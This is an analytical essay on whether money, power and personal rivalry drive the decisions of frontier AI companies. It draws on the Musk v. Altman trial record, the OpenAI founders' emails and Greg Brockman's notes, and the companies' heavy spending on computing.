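# Money, power and rivalry in the decisions of frontier AI companies, and what the public makes of them

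## What did the AI companies promise, and what would show their real motives?

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI systems that are among the most capable so far. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Their leaders say they build the technology to make it safe and spread its benefits widely. Some of these companies are now worth more than a trillion dollars, and several of their leaders no longer trust each other. Critics conclude that money, power and personal feuds explain the companies' decisions better than the stated purposes do.

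Most of the five companies name artificial general intelligence (AGI) as their goal. The term roughly means AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work, but the exact definition varies by company. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, cites that definition alongside a 2023 paper in which Google DeepMind researchers graded AGI in five levels, the lowest of which matches an unskilled person. Money has also depended on the definition. According to The Decoder, an earlier agreement between OpenAI and its backer Microsoft added to the Charter's wording the condition that the system be able to generate around $100 billion in returns for early investors.

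Each of the five has also published a safety framework, a set of rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a given level of danger. The dispute about motives starts with the companies' founding promises, which are older and much broader than these recent, fairly technical frameworks.

### The companies and their founding purposes

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and a few others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In their launch statement, reprinted in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), they promised to work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and said they wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". In an early account of its mission, OpenAI also pledged not to keep information private for private benefit, though it expected to withhold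 some technologies for safety reasons. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman restated promises to help other organisations with safety instead of racing them once AGI was close, and to cap shareholders' earnings. A nonprofit foundation still controls the business, and its stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, put the whole company's reported valuation that November at $1.25 trillion.

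Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, both formerly of OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 with five colleagues. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for "the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, while the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, according to figures in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

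Google DeepMind is the oldest of the laboratories. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, hoping to build general intelligence and use it to solve scientific problems. Google bought it in 2014, so it has no market price of its own. Google's parent company, Alphabet, controls it, and the Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of Alphabet's votes. According to *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), a sketch of three AI leaders based on the journalist Kevin Roose's book about them, Hassabis had instead expected scientists and world leaders to govern the laboratory that built modern AI, and the public to see the results only after the big problems were solved.

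Musk left OpenAI after its other founders refused him more control, and he launched xAI in July 2023. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) reported that its purpose was to "understand the true nature of the universe". Musk had also said he wanted "a third option" beside OpenAI and Google, according to Engadget (2023). In February 2026 his rocket company SpaceX took over xAI, which the deal valued at $250 billion, a fifth of the combined firm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The combined firm was worth about $1.95 trillion in November. Musk's control is nearly complete. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), he would decide any matter that needed shareholders' approval, including who sits on the board.

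Unlike the other four companies, Meta made no founding promise about AI. Mark Zuckerberg started it as Facebook in 2004, added an AI research laboratory in 2013, and in 2025 announced that it aimed to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. Special shares give him a majority of the votes. Meta's record is a useful comparison because the company never claimed to put other goals above profit. If the companies with loftier charters behave much as Meta does, the charters probably have little effect on their behavior.

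OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each founded in response to other AI companies. OpenAI's founders feared that Google would own the technology. Musk testified in 2026 that Google then had all the money, computers and talent, and "there was no counterbalance", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Dario Amodei presents Anthropic as a safer version of what came before it, and xAI was Musk's alternative to both OpenAI and Google. A promise to be safer implies a comparison with a competitor, so rivalry was part of the ideal from the start. That makes it hard to argue, as critics sometimes do, that rivalry came later and spoiled the ideal.

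### The charge against the leaders

*Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission, ended in May 2026. Jurors found unanimously that he had sued too late, so they never ruled on the mission or anyone's motives. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* described a growing public fear that the people racing to control AI are "driven less by humanity-saving ideals than by money, power and personal rivalries". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said the motive was power and asked whether anybody really believed that love of humanity was behind any of it.

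Aguirre's remark goes further than a charge of hypocrisy. A hypocrite can hold an ideal and fall short of it, but Aguirre implies that the companies would have made the same decisions without their ideals. He is not a neutral observer, since his institute campaigns for strict limits on AI development. The testimony came from a case in which each side gained by making the other look greedy.

Still, the charge has some basis. Axios' *The death of AI idealism*, written during the trial, relies mostly on two facts. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, agreed on the stand that he had helped found a laboratory free from the need for financial returns, then acknowledged that his stake in its for-profit arm might be worth between $20 billion and $30 billion. And when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for wanting to restrict the use of its models in mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, competitors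 accepted the terms Anthropic had refused, although Anthropic's refusal is itself some evidence against the article's thesis.

Altman defended OpenAI's for-profit structure in court as the only way to raise the money the work required, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk testified that he, too, had been open to a for-profit arm, provided that its profits were limited, that it did not come to dominate the nonprofit, and that it would cease to exist once AGI was "figured out". They disagree about how much money the mission needed and who would end up in charge of it.

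### Five explanations for the same act

"Money, power and rivalry" runs together three explanations that can come apart, and it leaves out two more that involve no bad faith.

The simplest motive is personal wealth. Stakes like Brockman's show that the temptation exists, but not that he gave in to it, because the founder of a very successful company ends up rich whatever he wanted at the start. OpenAI's plans mixed public benefit and personal gain from the beginning. In 2015, Altman proposed a venture "for the good of the world" and planned "startup-like compensation" for the people who would build it, as The New York Times' *What Elon Musk’s legal clash with Sam Altman is really about* recounts.

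Control over the technology is a separate motive from wealth. A leader may care little about another billion dollars but a great deal about being the one who decides what a very powerful AI system is for. Mother Jones' *The Oligarchy Is Afraid of Itself Too* (2026) describes the trial as a fight over who has power and who should have it. The law can also separate control from wealth. For example, the single share that gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the vote carries no economic rights.

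Another motive is rivalry with a particular person. A leader with this motive cares who the competitor is as well as how strong they are, and would be less upset to lose to a stranger. According to Axios, Musk was obsessed with the idea of Hassabis and his corporate bosses dominating AI. VandeHei writes that Amodei deeply distrusts Altman.

A fourth possibility is that the leader sincerely believes his own company is the safest winner. Amodei has likened himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, helped start the American bomb project because he feared Nazi Germany would build a bomb first, and later fought to restrain the bomb's use. On this view, it is responsible to build a dangerous technology quickly if someone worse will otherwise build it. VandeHei thinks Amodei's belief is genuine but can't tell whether Amodei sees China or Altman as the reckless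 party. If it is Altman, sincere belief would be very hard to distinguish from personal rivalry.

Finally, competitive pressure would constrain almost any leader, even one who would prefer to go slowly. A company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors to companies that don't, and the technology may arrive just as soon. Hassabis is the usual example, a scientist in what VandeHei calls "a race he didn't want". Anthropic makes a similar case for itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the company's share-offering document that it will not slow the pace of frontier development on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. The excuse is convenient, but it may also be true.

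Outsiders can learn little about a company's motives from its conduct alone, because different motives can lead to the same decision. Suppose a developer plans eight weeks of safety tests for a new model and a release on 1 June. In late April its chief executive cuts the tests to four weeks and releases the model on 1 May. The chief executive may want a successful launch to raise the price of a coming share sale, may want the company's system to become the one that governments depend on, or may be unable to bear seeing a former colleague launch first. The executive may also sincerely believe that a competitor is careless and that every month it leads is dangerous. Or large customers may have said that they will sign with whoever releases first, and the board could be ready to replace any executive who loses them.

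Evidence favors one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation. Suppose a leader who wants money would release early 80% of the time, and a leader who sincerely fears a careless rival would do so 70% of the time. An observer who began at even odds should, after an early release, move to 8 to 7, or about 53%, in favor of money. The numbers are made up, but an early release is weak evidence of motive whenever the two probabilities are similar. People who already think the worst of AI executives and people who already admire them can both feel confirmed by the same launch.

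It would be easier to tell the explanations apart if the circumstances changed: if the chief executive owned no shares, a stranger ran the competing company, the competitor were known to test more carefully, or a law required every developer to complete the same eight weeks of testing. A leader under competitive pressure should welcome that law, since it removes the penalty for waiting. A leader who sincerely wants the safest company to win should be willing to let a more careful competitor lead. OpenAI's promise to assist instead of racing more or less commits it to doing so. Few leaders have faced that choice in a way that outsiders could check.

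People have several motives at once, and one motive can strengthen another. Someone who wants control, for example, will find it easy to believe that the world is safer if he has it. It still helps to tell motives apart because the remedies differ. A new chief executive would fix a problem caused by one man's feud, but only rules that bind every company would help if the cause is competitive pressure.

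### Three tests and their weaknesses

One test of the leaders' motives is to compare what they wrote in private with what they said in public. A mission statement is weak evidence of motive because it is easy to write and helps to recruit idealistic staff. If their private messages were mostly about money and control, that would considerably strengthen the case that these were their real motives, while private worry about the future of humanity would weaken it somewhat.

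But people also write private messages to persuade. In a private reply that Fortune (2026) quoted from the trial exhibits, Musk apologised for being hurtful, then added that "the fate of civilization is at stake". He may have been sincere, or he may have been justifying a grudge to himself. The exhibits are also unrepresentative. Opposing lawyers picked them for their effect, and the lawsuit exposed far more of OpenAI's papers than outsiders have seen of Anthropic's or DeepMind's. OpenAI may look worse partly because outsiders have read more of its messages.

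A difference between two statements doesn't show which one is honest. Mowshowitz thinks that when Anthropic wrote for investors, it played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If that is right, the company made itself sound greedier to investors than it is.

A second test is what leaders did when safety meant giving up money, market share or power, because actions are harder to fake than written statements. Anthropic seems to have made such a sacrifice when it refused the Pentagon's terms, since it lost a customer and competitors took the business.

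A company that gives up money on principle may still expect to profit from doing so. A reputation for caution can attract customers and researchers, and a company that loses a contract can gain from the publicity. Outsiders also don't see all of a company's decisions, because it has good reason to announce its refusals but not the times it gave way. Even a real financial sacrifice is evidence only against greed, not against a desire for power or a wish to beat rivals. A founder with $20 billion may happily trade some of it for control, or for the pleasure of beating someone. If outsiders find no case of a company giving up money, greed is only one possible explanation, because a company under severe pressure may have had none to spare.

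The remaining test is whether a company's conduct changed when its incentives did. If a company keeps to its ideals only while doing so requires little sacrifice, those ideals probably weren't the main reason for its decisions. OpenAI is the obvious example. Its founders promised that it would be free from the need to generate a financial return when they had donors and no product, and within four years they had created a company for investors.

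What a company knows often changes at the same time as its incentives. When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in 2019, which limited investors' returns, it said it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing and talented staff, and that no existing legal structure fitted its mission. An organisation that discovers its goal costs a hundred times more than it thought will change course even if its members have good motives. Outsiders may be unable to tell for years whether it did so because of what it learned or because it gave up its principles for money.

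The five companies face roughly the same market but have very different owners, so comparing them can help reveal their motives. Hassabis does not have to raise money from outside investors, no shareholder can outvote Musk, and a trust with no financial stake chooses most of Anthropic's directors. If all five companies cut the same corners in the same months, competitive pressure is the most likely reason. When one behaves differently under the same pressure, its leader or structure probably matters. But five companies is a very small sample, and the founders chose these structures or sold their companies into them, presumably for some of the same motives the comparison is meant to reveal.

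## What do the founders' private papers show about OpenAI?

Elon Musk's lawsuit made public most of the surviving messages between OpenAI's founders, and OpenAI published others in its own defense. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts them in chronological order, usually with the minute each was sent. They show what Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told one another years before any of them had a legal case to argue.

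### Before and after the launch

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI and promised to support regulation. Musk answered two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

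Concern for the world and rivalry with Google are part of the same argument here, and nearly all of it depends on the premise that nobody can stop AI. Anyone who accepts that premise only has to decide who should build AI first, and most founders will choose themselves.

A month later Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people settle doubtful cases about its use: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Even this early, idealistic plan gave a very small group a great deal of power. Altman also wanted researchers to receive shares in Y Combinator's startups, so that their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built. Musk agreed to all of it in June. In a November email he objected that the shares muddied people's incentives, and suggested an ordinary company "with a parallel nonprofit". In a post about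 the dispute, OpenAI (2024) cited that email as evidence that Musk questioned the nonprofit form from the start. But it was one remark, and he went along with the nonprofit and paid for much of it.

In private, the founders were frank about using their ideals to recruit. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent". In January 2016, after a critic warned that publishing everything could be dangerous, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but he favored sharing everything in the meantime "for recruitment purposes". When Brockman drafted answers for a Wired article that March, he said openness was best for the world, allowed for an exception if a technology proved dangerous, and did not mention recruitment.

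The private and public explanations differed, but not by much. An ideal can help with hiring and still be sincere, and OpenAI needed something besides money to offer. On launch day Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole staff. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

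Musk wrote to Brockman in February 2016 that the rival laboratory DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

### The fight over control in 2017

By the summer of 2017 the founders doubted that donations would ever be enough. Sutskever estimated in July that the hardware for AGI would cost up to $10 billion. The next day Brockman told Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, about a meeting with Musk. Brockman said Musk now thought that the nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be, and that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and, at an unspecified date, a government project.

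The founders couldn't agree on who would run the company. In late August, Brockman and Sutskever discussed their worries with Zilis. By her account, they could accept Musk being in charge for two or three years, but insisted that no single person should end up with absolute control of AGI. They also cared about their shares, and Brockman leaned toward an equal split. Musk replied to her summary within seven minutes, saying that this was very annoying and that she should encourage them to go and start a company.

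Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the equity. In an email on 13 September, he proposed to appoint four of the first seven directors. The board would then grow to twelve or sixteen, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". When OpenAI summarised the email in 2024, it ended the quotation at "company", although it printed the whole text further down. Two days after the email, Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation to serve as the new OpenAI.

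On 20 September Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they badly wanted to work with Musk and would give up equity and personal control to do it, but that the proposed structure offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want to keep such control. They no longer believed he would give it up, partly because he insisted on being chief executive while saying he hated the job. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and it seemed foolish to them to guard against that by giving Musk the chance to create one.

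They were almost as hard on Altman. They said they didn't understand why he also cared so much about the title of chief executive, and that the reasons he gave had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the thought of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions, and that they hadn't pressed the question of control because their equity seemed good enough.

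The letter is the most useful document from these years for judging motives. Brockman and Sutskever told the two people whose help they most needed that they suspected Musk of wanting control and Altman of political ambition, and they admitted to greed, or something close to it, in themselves. Their fear of one man owning AGI also seems sincere, since it would be odd to invent it for a letter that might lose them their main donor. But opposing one-man control also served their own interests, because any limit on Musk's control left more of it for his co-founders.

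Musk replied nine minutes later. He told his co-founders that they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". Within an hour he also withdrew his earlier offer.

Musk made this complaint five days after registering a for-profit company, and he returned to the nonprofit only when his partners balked at giving him control. That timing suggests he was not acting as a donor defending a charity, although the complaint reads that way on its own. The complaint was still fair, because he had no reason to donate money if the others meant to build a company and own it.

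Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" A day later Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with it. Those assurances became the core of Musk's case because Brockman was keeping private notes at the time.

### Brockman's notes and OpenAI's fuller text

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted Brockman's notes in January 2026, when she refused OpenAI's request to throw out Musk's claims without a trial. At that stage a court has to read the evidence in favor of the side resisting dismissal, here Musk, so she was not deciding what Brockman had meant. Her ruling, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, quotes the best-known entry, which begins with Brockman calling this "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". He wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he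 would choose, and then asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

Sources disagree about when Brockman wrote the entry. The judge dated it to September 2017, while Local News Matters, reporting from the courtroom, put it in August. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) placed it days after Brockman had told Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, which makes it look like a betrayal. The entry's wording fits an earlier date better. Brockman went on to discuss "accepting Elon's terms" and whether the others could overrule Musk, which they were negotiating in late August and early September. Musk withdrew those terms on 20 September, before anyone assured him that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. If the earlier date is right, Brockman and Sutskever admitted this thinking to Musk soon afterwards, in "Honest Thoughts".

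The next lines of the entry are more awkward for OpenAI than the famous one. Brockman thought that Musk's terms would ruin both the founders' ability to choose and "the economics". OpenAI has always said it refused the terms because one-man control would be dangerous. That may well have been the main reason, but if Brockman expected to do worse financially by accepting, the refusal wasn't a financial sacrifice.

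The other entries date from November 2017. OpenAI responded to Musk's use of them the day after the judge's ruling with *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which prints longer extracts around the lines Musk's lawyers had quoted. The added text helps OpenAI a great deal in some places and hardly at all in others.

Of the founders' private papers, the notes of a September 2017 call help OpenAI most. According to the judge's summary, Musk insisted throughout that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". In the longer extract, however, he used that phrase for the company he hoped to create. He asked how to get "from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and also a for-profit corporation of some kind. He wanted the nonprofit to survive "in some form" and warned the others not to lose the moral high ground during the change.

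In his notes of 6 November, after breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote, "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. The fuller notes suggest a preference more than a plot. Sutskever had said that his views weren't set in stone and that he could be happy in a nonprofit. Altman mostly wanted the two of them to be content and undistracted. Later in the notes, Brockman ranked a for-profit with the right controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting third. OpenAI says Musk and his staff knew of the preference, but it differed from the message Zilis had carried to Musk six weeks earlier.

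Brockman also wrote, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". If they became a for-profit three months later, he reasoned, "then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers argued that this showed Brockman worrying about how to conceal his plans. By OpenAI's account, Musk had asked the two to commit to the nonprofit on his terms, which included two more board seats for him and a promise not to quit for a time, and they never agreed. Brockman's next lines support OpenAI's account. He wrote that they had to say they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. He was being fairly honest in refusing to make a promise he might break.

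"The true answer is that we want him out," Brockman wrote of Musk. He couldn't see OpenAI becoming a for-profit without a nasty fight, and he expected that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". OpenAI replies that Brockman and his colleagues considered removing Musk from the board and decided against it, partly because Sutskever felt it would be morally wrong. That reply addresses the wish to remove Musk, but it doesn't really address Brockman's view that Musk would be correct to say they hadn't been honest. Brockman was making a prediction rather than admitting to dishonesty, but sixteen months later OpenAI did create a for-profit arm without Musk.

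The line that did Brockman the most damage in headlines looks better for him in context. After a meeting with Musk, he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt". In the longer extract, Musk had just told them that nobody would give them $10 billion, but he encouraged them to try anyway and offered to take a lesser title to help. Brockman came away feeling that he owed Musk fair treatment. That feeling may not have lasted, because within days he wrote, under the heading "our plan", that "it would be nice to be making ..." and that they might switch to a for-profit after all.

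OpenAI's post doesn't discuss that later entry or, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, the question about $1 billion. The extracts it prints also have gaps. It gives no notes from the time to support some of its worst claims about Musk, including that he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and spoke of his children controlling AGI. Altman has repeated the claim about the children under oath, but he is Musk's opponent.

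ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reports that the judge thought the notes could be read in several ways, some perhaps innocent and one supporting fraud. Brockman was working through his thoughts over a few months, and he changed his mind as he went. The notes show that he was thinking about money, but it is much harder to tell how much of what he did was for money, because he wrote about the mission, his guilt and his irritation with Musk in the same pages. The weight they carry is also somewhat unfair to him, since he wrote down what he felt and nobody has produced a journal by Altman or Musk. Without comparable papers from the other four companies, readers can't tell whether a founder who dreams of a billion dollars is unusual in this industry.

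### The Tesla proposal and Musk's departure

The founders spent the winter looking for money. In January 2018 they considered selling digital tokens to the public, a plan Musk first supported and then rejected. On 31 January he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that the only solutions he could see were a major expansion of OpenAI, a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, or perhaps both.

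That night Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, advised Musk that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". Musk forwarded the advice to the others a few hours later and called it exactly right. The judge's order lists the phrase among Musk's proposals of 2017, but it was Karpathy's and came later. Musk had already raised the general idea, and in the notes of 6 November Sutskever said he didn't want to be locked into Tesla.

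The proposal would have solved the money problem and given Musk the control his co-founders had denied him in September. It is therefore consistent with both a wish for power and a sincere belief that only Tesla could pay for the work. Musk did think the situation was desperate. He thought even Tesla had only a small chance of counterbalancing Google, and he wrote that December that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

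Brockman had answered Musk's gloomy email the same evening. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," he wrote, and to keep it they should try their best to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he added. It is strange to call morality a tool, and Musk had talked of the moral high ground in much the same way, but Brockman still argued against a race in a private email to a donor who was asking for speed and scale.

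Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018. Brockman testified that Musk told the staff he would pursue AI at Tesla without regard for safety. AFP's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk* reported that, as Brockman recalled, Musk said there was no purpose in sheep dictating safety if the wolves did not. Musk kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020, nearly $10 million in all, which he would have had little reason to do if he cared only about control.

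The court cared more about what Musk knew after he left than about why he left. A few weeks after he resigned, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew, since he couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so it could become "a closed, for profit thing". Zilis wrote to Musk that March about an investment with a capped return, and Altman sent him draft terms in August, but Musk didn't reply to Altman. The judge found no evidence that Altman ever told him the details of the cap, or told him that OpenAI had moved nearly all of its assets out of the nonprofit. When Musk read in October 2022 that OpenAI was worth $20 billion, he texted Altman that it was "a bait and switch". According to OpenAI, he had declined several offers of shares.

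### What three weeks of testimony added

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk told jurors that the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity". Altman replied that OpenAI had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he couldn't have the company to himself. In AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Altman recalls that the founders started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". The 2017 emails support his account of what Musk asked for. AP also reported that Altman and Musk had both competed to be chief executive, so Altman had a personal interest in opposing Musk's control.

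Brockman invested no money to get his stake of nearly $30 billion, Newsday reported. In an earlier deposition, he said becoming a billionaire was a secondary motive but "definitely mattered" to him, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026). On the stand, he said a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, Brockman conceded that he had not.

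Molo's question was effective theater, but it doesn't prove much about 2017. According to Local News Matters' report on the testimony, one split that Brockman and Sutskever proposed that year would have given each of them 11%. With that share, Brockman would have reached his billion once the company was worth about $9 billion. He ended up with a smaller share, about 3.5%, but the company was worth $852 billion at the time of the trial, so most of his fortune comes from growth he can hardly have planned on.

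He defended the result as good for the mission. He testified that the nonprofit's stake was worth as much as $200 billion, and that OpenAI's yearly spending on computing had grown from $30 million in 2017 to $50 billion, which no charity could have paid. The growth in costs is a strong argument for having investors of some kind, but it does little to show how large the founders' own shares needed to be.

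Altman's financial interest in OpenAI is less direct. He holds no shares in the company, but a court document listed more than $2 billion of his holdings in companies that do business with it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). Molo pressed him on several of these holdings, some of which are more serious conflicts than others. His $3.2 million stake in the chip maker Cerebras, for example, is less than a thousandth of his fortune, so it is unlikely to be the reason for OpenAI's $10 billion computing deal with that company.

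Altman's $1.7 billion stake in Helion, a fusion power company, is equal to roughly two-fifths of the $4 billion that Forbes estimates he is worth. Helion has no revenue, so its value depends almost entirely on expectations, which a large customer can raise. Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. He said he then recused himself on both sides of the agreement, which was signed in 2024. He remained on Helion's board until March 2026.

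Altman's stake in Reddit was worth over $600 million when the company went public in 2024. That May, OpenAI made a content deal with Reddit, which GeekWire valued at $200 million. Altman had led the talks, but he said that other people were in the room and that the board approved the final terms. His lack of OpenAI shares is therefore weaker evidence of indifference to money than it sounds, though none of this proves that he ran OpenAI to enrich himself. Molo made a related point about Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, in which Altman said he held no equity in OpenAI but, according to The Mendocino Voice, didn't mention an indirect interest.

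Some of the harshest testimony about Altman concerned his honesty. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged* (2026) reports that Sutskever told the court he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. The board fired Altman in November 2023. Within days, Altman returned, Sutskever reversed his position, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had removed Altman, left the board. Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati, who briefly served as interim chief executive, also testified that Altman had lied to or misled people. Altman said he disagreed with their assessments.

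Sutskever is probably the most credible of these witnesses, because he estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion and stood to lose if Musk won. That stake is also a reason to give somewhat less weight to his remark that OpenAI's mission "is larger than the structure". Dishonesty doesn't reveal a person's motive, because people can lie for money, power or a cause. The episode is better evidence about power, because OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, but the one dismissal it made lasted a few days.

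The trial examined Musk less closely, although he had more to gain from it than anyone. His own expert witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described the huge financial incentives to reach AGI first and agreed that they would apply to Musk too if Tesla was trying to build it. OpenAI's lawyers also told the court that when Brockman proposed a settlement two days before the trial, with both sides dropping their claims, Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". The judge kept the message from the jury because OpenAI should have raised it while Musk was on the stand. If the quotation is accurate, Musk was at least partly trying to hurt them.

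### The verdict and the appeal

The nine jurors took two hours on 18 May to decide that Musk had sued too late. He had filed suit in August 2024. The cut-off dates for his three claims were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, according to The American Bazaar. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been ready to "dismiss on the spot".

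The verdict form covered only the time limits, The Decoder (2026) noted, so OpenAI can't fairly claim that the court cleared its founders. Musk can't fairly claim that it condemned them either, but he tried to, writing that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!"

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and the press had reported no ruling by early December 2026. If he wins, a new jury might decide the claims themselves. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) lists the two claims he brought to trial against Altman and Brockman as breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. These claims depend mainly on what the two men did with a charity's assets and what they gained, so even a new jury could decide both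 without settling why they did it.

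## How does the need for capital limit a company's choices?

Musk and Altman disagreed in court about almost everything except the cost of building advanced AI. Trial evidence summarised by Hürriyet Daily News showed that the industry's leaders were already arguing about that cost in private nearly a decade ago. If they were right about it, some of what critics blame on greed would have happened under almost any leader.

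### From better models to faster growth

Developers have mostly made their models better by training them with more computing power. OpenAI told Microsoft that its systems would become far more powerful with more data and more computers. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, testified that this meant "giant data centers, full of very expensive computers and networks".

Donors weren't going to give OpenAI the capital it needed. Musk was among its largest donors and gave about $38 million in all, according to the court order on FindLaw. Microsoft's first investment was $1 billion, about 26 times as much. But investors expect a profit, and a bigger one when the venture looks doubtful. Scott said most people at Microsoft were very skeptical of OpenAI's claims at the time.

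An AI company with investors needs something to sell, and its sales have to keep growing because each new generation of models tends to cost more than the last. Serving more customers also raises its costs, because every answer uses computing power.

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and expenses of $34.5 billion, more than half of them for computing and infrastructure, according to filings for its share offering reported in MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but the company still made an operating loss of $567 million. One cause was $5 billion of computing bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity ordered years ahead, according to the filing quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of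 short-term compute*.

So Anthropic orders years ahead. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, including $121 billion on Google's cloud, with some payments due as late as 2045. An earlier draft of the prospectus showed $518 billion of computing that the company largely could not cancel (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. If sales stayed at their third-quarter level, they would bring in $68 billion over a year, which would not cover those payments, let alone salaries. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $116 billion a year.

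These contracts make caution more expensive. If Anthropic holds back a new model for three months, it still owes nearly $18 billion for computers over that period, and it probably earns less from them. But Anthropic signed the contracts voluntarily, so they are partly a result of its own ambition and only partly an outside limit on its choices.

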